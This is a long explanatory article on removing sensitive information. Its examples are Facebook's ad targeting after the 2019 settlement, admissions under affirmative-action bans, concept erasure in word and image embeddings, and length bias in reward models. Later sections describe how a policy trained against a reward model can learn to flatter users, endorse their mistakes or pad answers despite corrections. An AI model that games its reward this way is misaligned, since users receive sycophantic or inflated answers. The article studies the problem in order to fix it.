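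Deleting the demographic inputs did not reduce the skew, as measured by the ratio in the last column. When the researchers repeated the race test with fresh random lists, the two tools did not differ significantly for white lists, but the new tool was slightly and significantly more skewed for Black lists. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the political skew as somewhat smaller under the new tool. The gap in percentage points did shrink for Democrats, but the new audiences also contained fewer North Carolina voters of either party. These figures cover only people on the reference lists, and the race and politics of most users in each audience are unknown.

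Brookings' *Solving the problem of racially discriminatory advertising on Facebook* reports a separate audit that Zang ran in 2020 and again in 2021. He measured the racial makeup of the North Carolina voters in each audience, starting from equal numbers of Black and white voters. Special Ad audiences built from Black voters were 83% Black in 2020 and 76% in 2021, and those built from white voters were 83% and 81% white. In 2020, a narrower list of Black voters who had common African American names and lived in mostly Black zip codes produced an audience that was 97% Black. The tool itself could no longer use zip codes, but an advertiser could still use them to choose whom to put on the list.

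### An employer's list

Because an all-female list is artificial, Sapiezynski and colleagues also ran a more natural test. They simulated an employer seeking applicants similar to its staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated about 12 million email addresses, covering every combination of two to five letters followed by @fb.com, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to accounts. They made a comparison list from random American phone numbers. They then built a Special Ad audience from each list and showed both audiences a generic job ad.

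The audience based on the random numbers was 54% male, and the one based on Facebook's employees was 88% male. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 15% of the first and 48% of the second. Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the second audience was much more male than the workforce it was based on.

The cut-off may explain this, because the tool keeps only the users who most resemble the list, and a strict cut-off magnifies differences between groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, each group's similarity scores follow a normal curve, and men score one standard deviation higher on average. Men are then 69% of the top half but 95% of the top 1%. If deleting some inputs shrinks the gap in average scores by a fifth, men still make up just over 90% of the top 1%. A drop of five percentage points, like the one for the all-female list, can therefore reflect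 a considerably larger loss of information about gender.

### Why deletion did so little

Sapiezynski and colleagues attribute the results to the way complex algorithmic systems work, not to a poor implementation of the settlement by Facebook. A proxy can arise only when an incentive remains and something correlates with the deleted feature. This tool still had a strong incentive and many such correlates.

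The incentive to use proxies for gender comes from the list. Lookalike Audiences predicts whether a person resembles the people on it, and when they are all women, resembling them largely means being a woman. Deleting the gender field didn't change the list, so the prediction target stayed the same. An insurer's formula, by contrast, predicts claims, and sex accounts for only a small part of them at most ages.

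The tool can still find correlates of demographics in the behavioural data that the settlement let it keep. The pages a person likes and the apps they install reveal a good deal about their sex, age and politics, which is an example of redundant encoding. In the earlier arithmetic, sixteen weak proxies were enough to recover 80% of a deleted variable, and machine-learning systems of this size can take thousands or even millions of inputs. Zang adds that racial groups tend to behave differently online and that Americans' networks of friends are racially homogeneous. He argues that with so many inputs, many different models can make nearly the same selections, including some that never use a demographic field. Others have cited this model multiplicity in favour of deletion, but here it counts against deletion because nothing in the tool's task favours choosing a fairer model.

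Judging by the random phone numbers, a different list would have weakened the incentive, but some skew would have remained because a second algorithm decides which members of an audience see an ad. When the researchers targeted three job ads at Special Ad audiences built from random users, men made up 54% of the people who saw the generic ad, 66% of those who saw an ad for artificial intelligence jobs, and 28% of those who saw an ad for supermarket jobs.

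### A chooser who keeps the aim

Facebook's tool reconstructed gender from other inputs because gender helped it match a list. A decision-maker may also knowingly keep pursuing a forbidden outcome. Economists have studied this case in university admissions, asking what a college will do if it values racial diversity but may not consider an applicant's race. Their result concerns optimisation under a constraint, so it would be the same for any hidden trait that a chooser values.

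Let q(x) be the expected academic quality of an applicant with visible traits x, and let λ be the amount of quality the college would give up for one more student from an underrepresented group. If the college can see who belongs to the group, it adds λ to the score of each member and admits the highest totals. Within each group it still takes the best applicants first. If it cannot see membership, the best it can do is rank applicants by

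q(x) + λ · p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that someone with those traits belongs to the group. Every trait that predicts membership gains or loses weight, whatever its connection with quality. A regression refitted without a forbidden variable has the same form, with that variable's old weight in place of λ.

*Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?* (Chan and Eyster, 2000) models a college that may not use group identity in admissions. The college generally fails to choose the best-qualified candidates from either group, because it partly randomises. A small example shows why it randomises. A college has 100 places and 200 applicants. Of the 100 applicants with high test scores, 20 belong to group B, and of the 100 with low scores, 60 do. Admitting by score alone would give the college 20 students from B, but it wants 30.

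If it has access to group membership, it replaces ten high scorers from group A with ten low scorers from B, leaving 90 students with high scores. If it has only scores, replacing a random high scorer with a random low scorer raises the expected number from B by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. It therefore needs 25 replacements to gain ten students from B, leaving only 75 with high scores. On average, five high scorers from B lose their places and fifteen low scorers from B get in.

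With a good proxy, the college needs fewer replacements. Suppose it also knows where applicants live, and finds that 90% of the low scorers from one district belong to B, compared with 10% of the high scorers from another. Replacing one of these high scorers with one of these low scorers adds 0.8 members of B on average, so 12.5 replacements are enough. Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2008) modelled this kind of substitution and concluded that colour-blind colleges shift weight from academic traits that predict performance to social traits that stand in for race. They estimated from data on several selective colleges that the loss, compared with using race openly, was about as large as the loss from ignoring standardised test scores.

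In the example without districts, a ban means a college must give up 2.5 high scorers for each additional student from B, instead of one. A college willing to give up one but not 2.5 stops pursuing diversity, and the average quality of its students rises. If a college is willing to give up 2.5 and insists on admitting as many students from B as before, the average quality of its students falls. This fits Chan and Eyster's conclusion that a ban always reduces diversity and may also lower average quality. They add that a partial ban can raise quality more than a total one.

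Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, looked for this behaviour at the University of California, Los Angeles. The university was under a state ban on affirmative action when protests over low Black enrolment led it to redesign its admissions in 2006. The underrepresented share of admitted students rose by about three percentage points, but most of the change was in which applicants the university chose within each racial or ethnic group. Within groups, decisions moved towards applicants who resembled the underrepresented ones, as the theory predicts. Judged by the university's own earlier choices, the resulting loss was four to five times as large as it would have been if the university had moved places directly from one group to another.

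With a fixed target, such a college can keep raising λ until it reaches that target, giving up more quality the worse its proxies are. The advertising tool recovers only as much of the deleted feature as its inputs allow, and nobody adjusts it to recover more.

### Correcting who sees the ad

Days after the 2019 settlement, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination (HUD, 2019). In June 2022, the case led to a Justice Department complaint against the company, by then renamed Meta. According to the Justice Department's page on *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta settled within days. It paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System", which adjusts an ad's delivery while the ad is running. A later agreement on targets extended court oversight to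 27 June 2026.

The system compares two sets of shares for each ad. One is each group's share of all the ads that the eligible audience, the users who fit the advertiser's criteria, saw in the previous 30 days. The other is the group's share of the times that Facebook has displayed this particular ad. The variance (an unusual use of the word) is

½ · Σ_g |eligible share of g − delivered share of g|

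If women and men each have an eligible share of 50%, and 60% of the ad's delivery has gone to women, the variance is 10%. The calculation uses the gender that users report and estimates race from surname and zip code. The correction therefore depends on zip code, which the 2019 settlement had withheld from the Lookalike tool.

Facebook sells each display of an ad by auction and normally sets the bids for the advertiser. When the measured variance is too high, the new system raises or lowers the bid for particular users. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that the component making these adjustments does not receive a user's race or gender. It receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance, and has learned which adjustment is likely to reduce that variance. The same redundant encoding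 that defeated deletion makes this possible. The system is not a subtractive fix as defined here, because it gives delivery a new goal.

That goal is measured against the eligible audience. If an advertiser could still use a Special Ad audience of 91% women, delivering 91% of the ads to women would count as no variance. Correcting delivery therefore could not have replaced the ban on the tool.

The settlement allows some housing ads to exceed its limits on racial variance. Of those displayed at least 300 times, 80.1% must have a variance of no more than 10%, and 56.8% no more than 5%. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, found that 81.3% and 58.8% met these limits in one reporting period. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays it. Guidehouse works from totals that Meta supplies and places no ads of its own.

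Imana and colleagues ran 36 pairs of identical ads, each for a day with a $20 budget, and turned the system on for one ad in each pair by declaring it a housing ad. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In the 18 pairs that tested gender, the variance had less room to fall, because in 15 of them it was already below 5% without the system. Since outsiders cannot see the eligible shares, the researchers estimated them from the average of the corrected ads, which makes those ads look somewhat closer to target than they may be. The change is still visible without that estimate. For example, the users who saw an ad for a hair product were 60–65% Black without the system and 43–44% Black with it.

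The correction reduced the number of people the ads reached by 9.82% on average and raised the price of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the ads reached fewer people in both groups. Meta has also voluntarily applied the system to job and credit ads, for which there is no published target. When the researchers declared the same ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its displays still went to Black users.

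Imana and colleagues also criticise the measure because it counts displays, so showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as balanced. It also gives small and large campaigns equal weight. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all displays, so a company could in principle meet the 81% target for ads with at least 1,000 displays while leaving most displays uncorrected. Imana and colleagues do not report that Meta has done either of these things.

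An alternative approach split the $20 equally among four separate campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For the same money, this generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, so at least part of the extra cost comes from how Meta built the correction.

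## Gender erased from language representations

Facebook had a gender field to delete, but text conveys gender through names, pronouns, job titles and habits of phrasing. Researchers have therefore used concept erasure to try to remove gender from the numbers a language model converts text into. This approach is attractive because redundant encoding should be easier to deal with when every clue, obvious or not, has to pass through the same few hundred numbers.

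### Gender as a direction

A vector, or embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text. A program learns word vectors from which words tend to occur together. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied 300-number vectors for three million words and phrases from Google News. Words with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions, and the differences between vectors capture relationships between words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer".

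To isolate gender, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs such as she–he and mother–father, subtracted one word from the other in each pair, and found the single direction g that best accounts for the ten differences. The product w · g then measures how female or male a word's vector w is. They removed that component,

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The method removed the component of a word's vector along the gender direction g (with g of length 1) and rescaled the result. It did this only for words whose definitions don't specify a gender, so "queen" kept its component and "nurse" lost it. A further step made each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs such as grandmother and grandfather.

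Bolukbasi and colleagues' correction worked well by the measures they chose. Crowd workers judged 19% of the top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before the correction and 6% after it. The vectors did about as well as before on standard tests of word similarity. They also noticed that gender can link two neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of its similarity to "softball" to the gender direction. The correction moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations closest to "softball", but they had no way to measure this indirect bias in general.

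Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that gender bias could still be recovered from word vectors after a correction meant to remove it. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female of the supposedly neutral words, as scored before the correction, and had an algorithm group the corrected vectors into two clusters without those scores. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words, and it predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before the correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

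Some of this clustering is harmless. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which should be close together in any sensible representation. But the classifier's success on thousands of words is harder to dismiss, and more worrying for anyone building a program to screen CVs, because the program could learn to prefer one set of implicitly gendered words without using the gender direction. Projection removes only one of 300 dimensions, so most distances between words hardly change.

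### Removing every direction a linear classifier can find

A linear classifier predicts a group from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used such classifiers to search for the directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues had missed. Their method, iterative null-space projection, first trains a linear classifier to predict gender. If its weights are w, the method subtracts from every vector its component along w,

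x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

after which the classifier's weighted sum is zero for everybody. (The vectors for which w · x = 0 form the null space of w.) A new classifier trained on the altered vectors will usually find another direction that predicts gender, so the method removes that one too, and continues until no linear classifier beats guessing.

After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten directions learned from data cut accuracy to 54.4%, while removing the ten directions given by hand-picked word pairs cut it only to 80.7%. The corrected vectors also passed both of Gonen and Goldberg's main tests, as their clusters no longer matched gender and a classifier with the same kind of curved boundary did no better than chance. However, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

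Ravfogel and colleagues also tested the method on about 393,000 online biographies, using each one to predict the person's profession. A biased classifier recognises female nurses more often than male nurses, and male surgeons more often than female surgeons, so its errors follow the proportion of women in each profession. With one type of vector, the correlation between that proportion and women's advantage in being recognised was 0.896, and null-space projection lowered it to 0.425. Deleting names and pronouns from the text itself was considerably less effective. When De-Arteaga and colleagues did this in an earlier experiment on the same collection, the correlation was still 0.71.

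*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection, along the difference between the average male and average female vectors, protects against linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds and disturbs the remaining information less.

### Why equal averages are enough

*LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) explains why a single projection can be enough. Let X be the vector and A the attribute to erase. X linearly guards A if, for every convex loss function, no predictor of the form b + WX has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Squared error and the logistic loss used to fit reward models are both convex. The paper proves that X linearly guards A exactly when every group has the same average vector.

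One half of the proof shows that if all groups have the same average vector, a linear predictor can do no better than one that gives everybody the same answer. For a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at the group's average prediction, by Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction for the group's average vector, which here is the same for every group. The other half shows that if the averages differ, some linear predictor does better than the best constant guess. Adding a small weight to that guess in the direction of the difference moves each group's predictions slightly the right way on average, which lowers the logistic loss.

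An eraser thus has only to equalise the averages. With two groups, let δ be the difference between their average vectors, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of X. The LEACE formula then reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction uses all the coordinates to estimate how far x lies towards one group or the other, and the formula subtracts that fraction of the difference. This map changes the vectors the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear maps (with a constant allowed) that equalise the averages.

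Suppose a vector has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The groups' averages differ by 2 in the first coordinate and are equal in the second. Setting the first coordinate to zero would equalise the averages and change the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with half of the second, which also equalises the averages but changes the vectors by 1.5. A classifier retrained afterwards has the same information available either way. The smaller change helps when a later layer was trained on the original vectors and must work without retraining.

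*LEACE* tests the method on the biographies, using vectors from the language model BERT. After erasure, linear classifiers could not recover gender better than chance. The typical gap between the profession classifier's recognition rates for women and men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But refitting the profession classifier on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement, even though linear classifiers still could not recover gender as a whole.

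### What a nonlinear classifier can still find

The theorem concerns averages, and two groups can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose X is always 0 for one group, and is +1 or −1 with equal chance for the other. Both averages are 0, so X linearly guards the group and LEACE would leave it unchanged. Yet X² is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second, so it identifies the group every time. A neural network can do the same with two hidden units, one that outputs X when X is positive and one that outputs −X when X is negative.

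Even a linear score can reveal information about the group here. If the groups are equally large, the rule "guess the second group when X exceeds 0.5" is right 75% of the time. The theorem does not rule this out, because the number of wrong guesses is not a convex loss.

Real data shows the same gap between linear and nonlinear classifiers. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from the vectors that four image models produced for celebrity photographs. They measured how well classifiers could still detect the attributes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random photograph with the attribute above a random one without it, where 0.5 is chance. On new photographs, linear classifiers averaged 0.538 to 0.554 and small neural networks averaged 0.863 to 0.903, depending on the image model.

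To stop every classifier, an eraser has to match the groups' entire distributions. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) train a neural network, KRaM, to push apart the vectors of texts that share the attribute, while keeping the total volume that the vectors occupy roughly constant. Without the constraint, the vectors would spread out, and a curved boundary could still separate the groups. Shrinking the volume would squeeze all the vectors together and hide everything else along with gender. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) instead look for a projection that minimises a distance between the two distributions which is zero only when they coincide. They call the method LEOPARD, and its stronger version applies LEACE first. The table gives their results for the biographies, with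 neural networks as the classifiers.

| Erasure | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Baseline without using the text | 53.5% | 33.5% |

The methods hide gender almost completely, but they lose between a fifth and a third of the accuracy in predicting profession. Saillenfest and Lemberger found a much smaller loss on a set of tweets, where they tried to hide whether the writer used African-American English while still telling happy tweets from sad ones. KRaM cut accuracy in predicting dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while accuracy in predicting mood fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. The tweets are split equally by dialect and by mood, whereas women and men are distributed very unevenly across professions.

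Ravfogel and colleagues had also used tweets, varying how strongly dialect was associated with mood. When half of the happy tweets were in African-American English, null-space projection lowered the accuracy of mood predictions from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it lowered accuracy from 84% to 67%.

### What complete erasure must cost

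No erasure method can completely remove an attribute associated with the task without also destroying some information about the task. Suppose that an erased vector carried no information about gender but still identified a person's profession. Because profession is associated with gender, anyone could use it to guess gender better than chance, which contradicts the assumption.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information can survive in total. It assumes that there are finitely many possible vectors, that each occurs in only one group, and that the eraser sees the vector but not the group label. Let X′ be the erased vector. Because X determines A, the information that X′ carries about X splits into two parts:

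I(X′; X) = I(X′; A) + I(X′; X | A)

Perfect erasure means the first part is zero. The second part can't exceed H(X | A), the uncertainty about X that remains once the group is known, so a perfect eraser can keep at most H(X | A).

Perfect erasure is possible whenever there are more distinct vectors than groups, or when the smallest principal inertia component, a measure of dependence between X and A, is zero. Reaching the limit on how much information can survive is harder, but the paper derives an eraser that reaches it when the groups' distributions are the same apart from the labels on the vectors. Suppose that group 1 uses words a and b equally often, group 2 uses words c and d equally often, and the groups are equally large. The eraser can send a and c to one code, and b and d to another. One of the original two bits of information survives, which is the maximum.

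If group 2 instead uses c three-quarters of the time, the same merger would leak information about the group, because the first code would be more common in group 2. The eraser can fix this by randomly sending c to the second code a third of the time. Erasure is again perfect, but only 0.66 bits remain, below the limit of 0.91.

These figures measure the number of distinctions, regardless of their meaning. The calculation does not require a and c to be similar, so an eraser could merge "nurse" with "plumber" and "teacher" with "surgeon" and still reach the limit. The surviving bit would be of little use to a program that needed to know the profession.

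### What remains inside subgroups

Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that gender could be unreadable across a whole dataset but still readable within a group, such as nurses. He and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, linear erasure over the whole dataset must leave the attribute readable within some group unless it also removes the linear signal for the task.

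Suppose that 20% of the women and 5% of the men in a dataset are nurses, and that a linear score gives 1 to nurses and 0 to everyone else. Women then average 0.20 and men 0.05. Erasure has to make these averages equal, and one way to do this is to subtract 0.15 from every woman's score. This removes the overall difference between women and men, but a female nurse now scores 0.85 and a male nurse 1, when both scored 1 before.

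The general argument uses an identity for a task with two outcomes:

Cov(X, A) = (1 − q) c₀ + q c₁ + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)

Here q is the share of cases with the positive outcome. Within each outcome, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between vector and attribute, μ₀ and μ₁ are the average vectors, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares of cases that have the attribute. Erasure makes the left side zero. If the outcomes still have different average vectors and the attribute is more common in one of them, the last term is not zero, so c₀ and c₁ cannot both be zero. He and colleagues use the term "conditional leakage" for information about the attribute that remains readable within an outcome. This leakage probably also explains part of what happened when the profession classifier in the LEACE paper was refitted.

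The main experiment by He and colleagues used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has already been treated. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table gives AUROC values for one image model. In the first two rows, the classifier is given the diagnosis and has to distinguish images with a tube from images without one among patients with the same diagnosis.

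| Classifier | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, best classifier | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The LEACE vectors would have passed two common audits. In the first, a linear classifier for tubes, fitted and tested on the data used for the erasure, scored exactly 0.5. In the second, the best classifier without access to the diagnosis scored 0.804, less than the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. Neither audit measures performance within a diagnosis, where the AUROC was still 0.771.

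The linear detector for collapsed lungs became much worse, and treated patients became harder to diagnose than untreated ones, which matches the nurse example. The neural network's performance dropped only slightly. Linear erasure therefore mostly harmed linear classifiers, which are also the only classifiers it is guaranteed to prevent from recovering the erased information.

The last column shows He and colleagues' alternative, which equalises the average vectors separately within each diagnosis. It avoids about three-quarters of the loss in the linear detector, with no detectable increase in the best classifier's success at finding tubes, but keeps the overall association between tubes and collapsed lungs. The discrimination-free insurance price is similar, since men as a group may still pay more if they drive more powerful cars.

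The evidence for this alternative covers fewer cases than the theorem. The hospital data had only 34 images per test set with a tube and no collapsed lung. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the reduction in damage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, though it was clear among the most strongly associated third. The leakage was general, and in the faces LEACE left between 91.5% and 97.3% of the information classifiers could originally detect within the subgroups.

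Complete nonlinear erasure would not solve this problem. Suppose the task result and the attribute are independent fair coin flips, and the erased vector records only whether they match. The vector alone gives no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the task result can work out the attribute with certainty.

### A score computed from an erased representation

The final layer of a standard reward model is linear. It computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector that represents the prompt and the answer. Erasure suits this design, and researchers have already used null-space projection on reward models to reduce their preference for long answers. If developers apply LEACE to that last vector, no choice of weights, even after retraining, can give the two groups different average scores in the data used for the erasure. In the earlier regression arithmetic,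 many weak proxies could together rebuild a deleted feature. A linear score cannot do that here, because every weighted combination of the remaining numbers has zero covariance with the erased attribute.

LEACE's guarantee is weaker when the reward is used to train a policy, because training compares answers to the same prompt, while LEACE equalises averages over all prompts. A reward could add a point to agreeing answers when the user is wrong and subtract a point when the user is right. If both kinds of prompt were equally common, the averages would match, but the policy would still learn to endorse mistakes. This is conditional leakage, with subgroups defined by whether the user is wrong.

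If the attribute is erased at an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers above it could still recover it from X² or something like it, though how much they would do so in practice is uncertain. *LEACE* describes an experiment that removed linear information about parts of speech at every layer of several language models. The prediction error of one of them, LLaMA 7B, rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions had no visible effect. The model evidently relied on this linear information and could not easily replace it. But its weights were fixed, and the paper does not settle whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to store the attribute nonlinearly.

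The protection also weakens on new data. The eraser makes the averages equal in the sample used to fit it, but only approximately equal in other data. The error grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples. This is one reason He and colleagues' linear classifiers scored slightly above 0.5 on new photographs, even though these came from the same collection as the old ones. A policy trained against a reward produces answers that differ systematically from those used to fit the eraser, and the theorem does not guarantee equal averages for the policy's answers.

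Policy training can also favour one group when the average scores are equal. In one example, the reference policy gives flattering and plain answers equally often, every plain answer scores 0, and flattering answers score +1 or −1 with equal chance. The covariance between flattery and the reward is zero, so the approximation for light training predicts no change. But the exact solution is exponential in the score, so high-scoring flattery gains more than low-scoring flattery loses. Flattering answers rise from 50% of the total to 61% at β = 1 and to 79% at β = 0.5.

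## Response length removed from reward models

Reward models tend to overvalue long answers, and researchers have tried to correct this with concept erasure and most other kinds of subtractive fix. Length is easy to measure exactly by counting words, but its influence is harder to remove because a good answer often needs more words than a bad one. A developer therefore has to remove part of that influence and keep the rest.

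### Why long answers score higher

The tendency to favour longer answers starts in the labels. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. An ordinary reward model trained on the same collection favoured longer answers even more often. It agreed with the raters on 86.8% of the pairs in which they had chosen the longer answer, but on only 39.3% of those in which they had chosen the shorter one. Together, these figures imply that the model favoured the longer answer in about 78% of pairs.

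AI judges also tend to prefer long answers, so using them instead of people doesn't solve the problem. Training a policy then amplifies the preference, as in the earlier example where a 55% preference led to a policy that behaved that way 98% of the time. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Singhal and colleagues that a reward based only on length could reproduce most of the improvement that policies gained from existing reward models.

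Some of the preference for longer answers is justified, because a longer answer may include a step that the shorter one skips. Studies collected by Lamparth and colleagues found that scores rise with length when the extra words add information, and that the rise levels off after roughly 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Removing the preference indiscriminately therefore does damage. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that two removal methods made a reward model worse at predicting raters' choices and more than doubled its failures on prompts for which raters wanted the longer answer.

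Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training data by length. Lamparth and colleagues report that on one dataset this cut the correlation between score and length from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On another, accuracy fell by 6.9 points, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

A simpler remedy is to subtract a fixed penalty for each character. Huang and colleagues tried 0.001 points per character on 33 reward models, and the average size of the correlation fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, partly because some models now favoured short answers. The same penalty cannot suit every reward model, because their scales differ. On a common benchmark in *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), the average scores for good and bad answers differed by 10.7 points under one reward model and 2.8 under another. A penalty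 of one point per 1,000 characters is therefore a mild correction for the first model and a severe one for the second.

### A separate score for length

The reward model in *ODIN* has two final layers, called heads, that read the same internal representation. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L, and their sum has to predict the raters' choices through the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Training also minimises

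|ρ(r_Q, L)| − ρ(r_L, L)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ is a correlation. This pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, and a normalisation step rules out the trivial solution in which the quality head's weights are all zero. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on r_Q alone.

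ODIN pushes the quality score towards zero correlation with length, even if longer answers really are better on average. This removes more than neutralising does, because a neutralised insurance premium can still correlate with sex.

The rank correlation between score and length, which the method was meant to reduce, fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on the raters' choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the new model still agreed with the raters far more often when they chose the longer answer (82.4%) than when they chose the shorter one (45.4%). These figures imply that it favoured the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, down from 78% but still more often than the raters did.

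A score can thus have no correlation with length over a whole dataset and still tend to be higher for the longer of two answers to the same prompt. The training term probably contributes to this. It measures the correlation separately among the winning and losing answers in a batch, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts.

The policies nevertheless improved. *ODIN* compares policies at equal answer lengths so that a judge's length bias cannot decide the result. With GPT-4 as the judge, policies trained on the quality head beat those trained on the ordinary reward model at every length from 210 tokens up, even though the ordinary runs had a larger tuning budget that included length penalties. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

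Later attempts to replicate the result were less successful. Lamparth and colleagues describe a test by Bu and colleagues in which ODIN's policy won 28% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 31%, though its answers were also shorter (206 tokens versus 261). Kim and colleagues (2026) found that ODIN's policy did worse than the uncorrected policy, but it also did worse than the model before training, so their re-implementation may have failed.

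Bu and colleagues proposed keeping the length head and letting its weight depend on the prompt, so that length still counts when a question calls for detail. Their policy won 37% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy and lost 28%, and its answers were about an eighth shorter. This result comes from a single training run, but it suggests that some of what ODIN discards is worth keeping.

### Subtracting the length trend

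Huang and colleagues correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

r(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(|y|)

They also assume that answers of different lengths are equally good on average. If so, any trend in the average score as length increases must come from the bonus. They estimate this trend with locally weighted regression, which fits a line around each length and gives the most weight to answers of similar length. They then subtract the fitted value for each answer's length from its score. The calculation takes 30 seconds for 300,000 answers on one processor.

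On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation across the 33 reward models from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points on average, and the worst-affected model lost about one point. The correction also changed fewer preferences in models that already had little length bias.

Huang and colleagues then used the calibrated scores to train policies. They scored five answers to each prompt, kept the best and worst, and trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reinforcement-learning stage. They tested the policies on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Its length-controlled win rate adjusts statistically for differences in length. Compared with training on the original scores, calibration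 raised this win rate by about 9.5 points for policies based on Llama 3 and 7 points for those based on Gemma 2.

The assumption of equal quality is weak. Suppose each additional 100 words adds 0.3 points of real quality on average, and raters' preference for length adds another 0.2. The fitted trend then rises by 0.5 points per 100 words, and subtracting it removes the justified 0.3 along with the unjustified 0.2. This is omitted-variable bias, with quality as the omitted variable.

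A developer who doubts the assumption can multiply the trend by a constant before subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues note that accuracy on RewardBench peaked when the constant was about 1.4, which subtracts more than the whole trend. Higher accuracy on that benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a correction is the right size.

### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal representation, using the kind of projection that earlier researchers used to remove gender from word vectors. They had a language model solve school maths problems from a collection called GSM8K. For each problem they kept an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer averaging 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477. The average difference between the internal vectors of padded and concise answers gives a direction p, which they scale to length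 1. They then delete the component of every vector h along p. If the final layer computes the score as w · h, the corrected score is

w · h − (w · p)(p · h)

This has the same form as subtracting a multiple of the word count, but it uses p · h, a measure of verbosity learned from examples, instead of the count.

The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. Padding doesn't make an answer less correct, so ideally it would not change the result.

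| Reward model | Concise, original | Concise, projected | Padded, original | Padded, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
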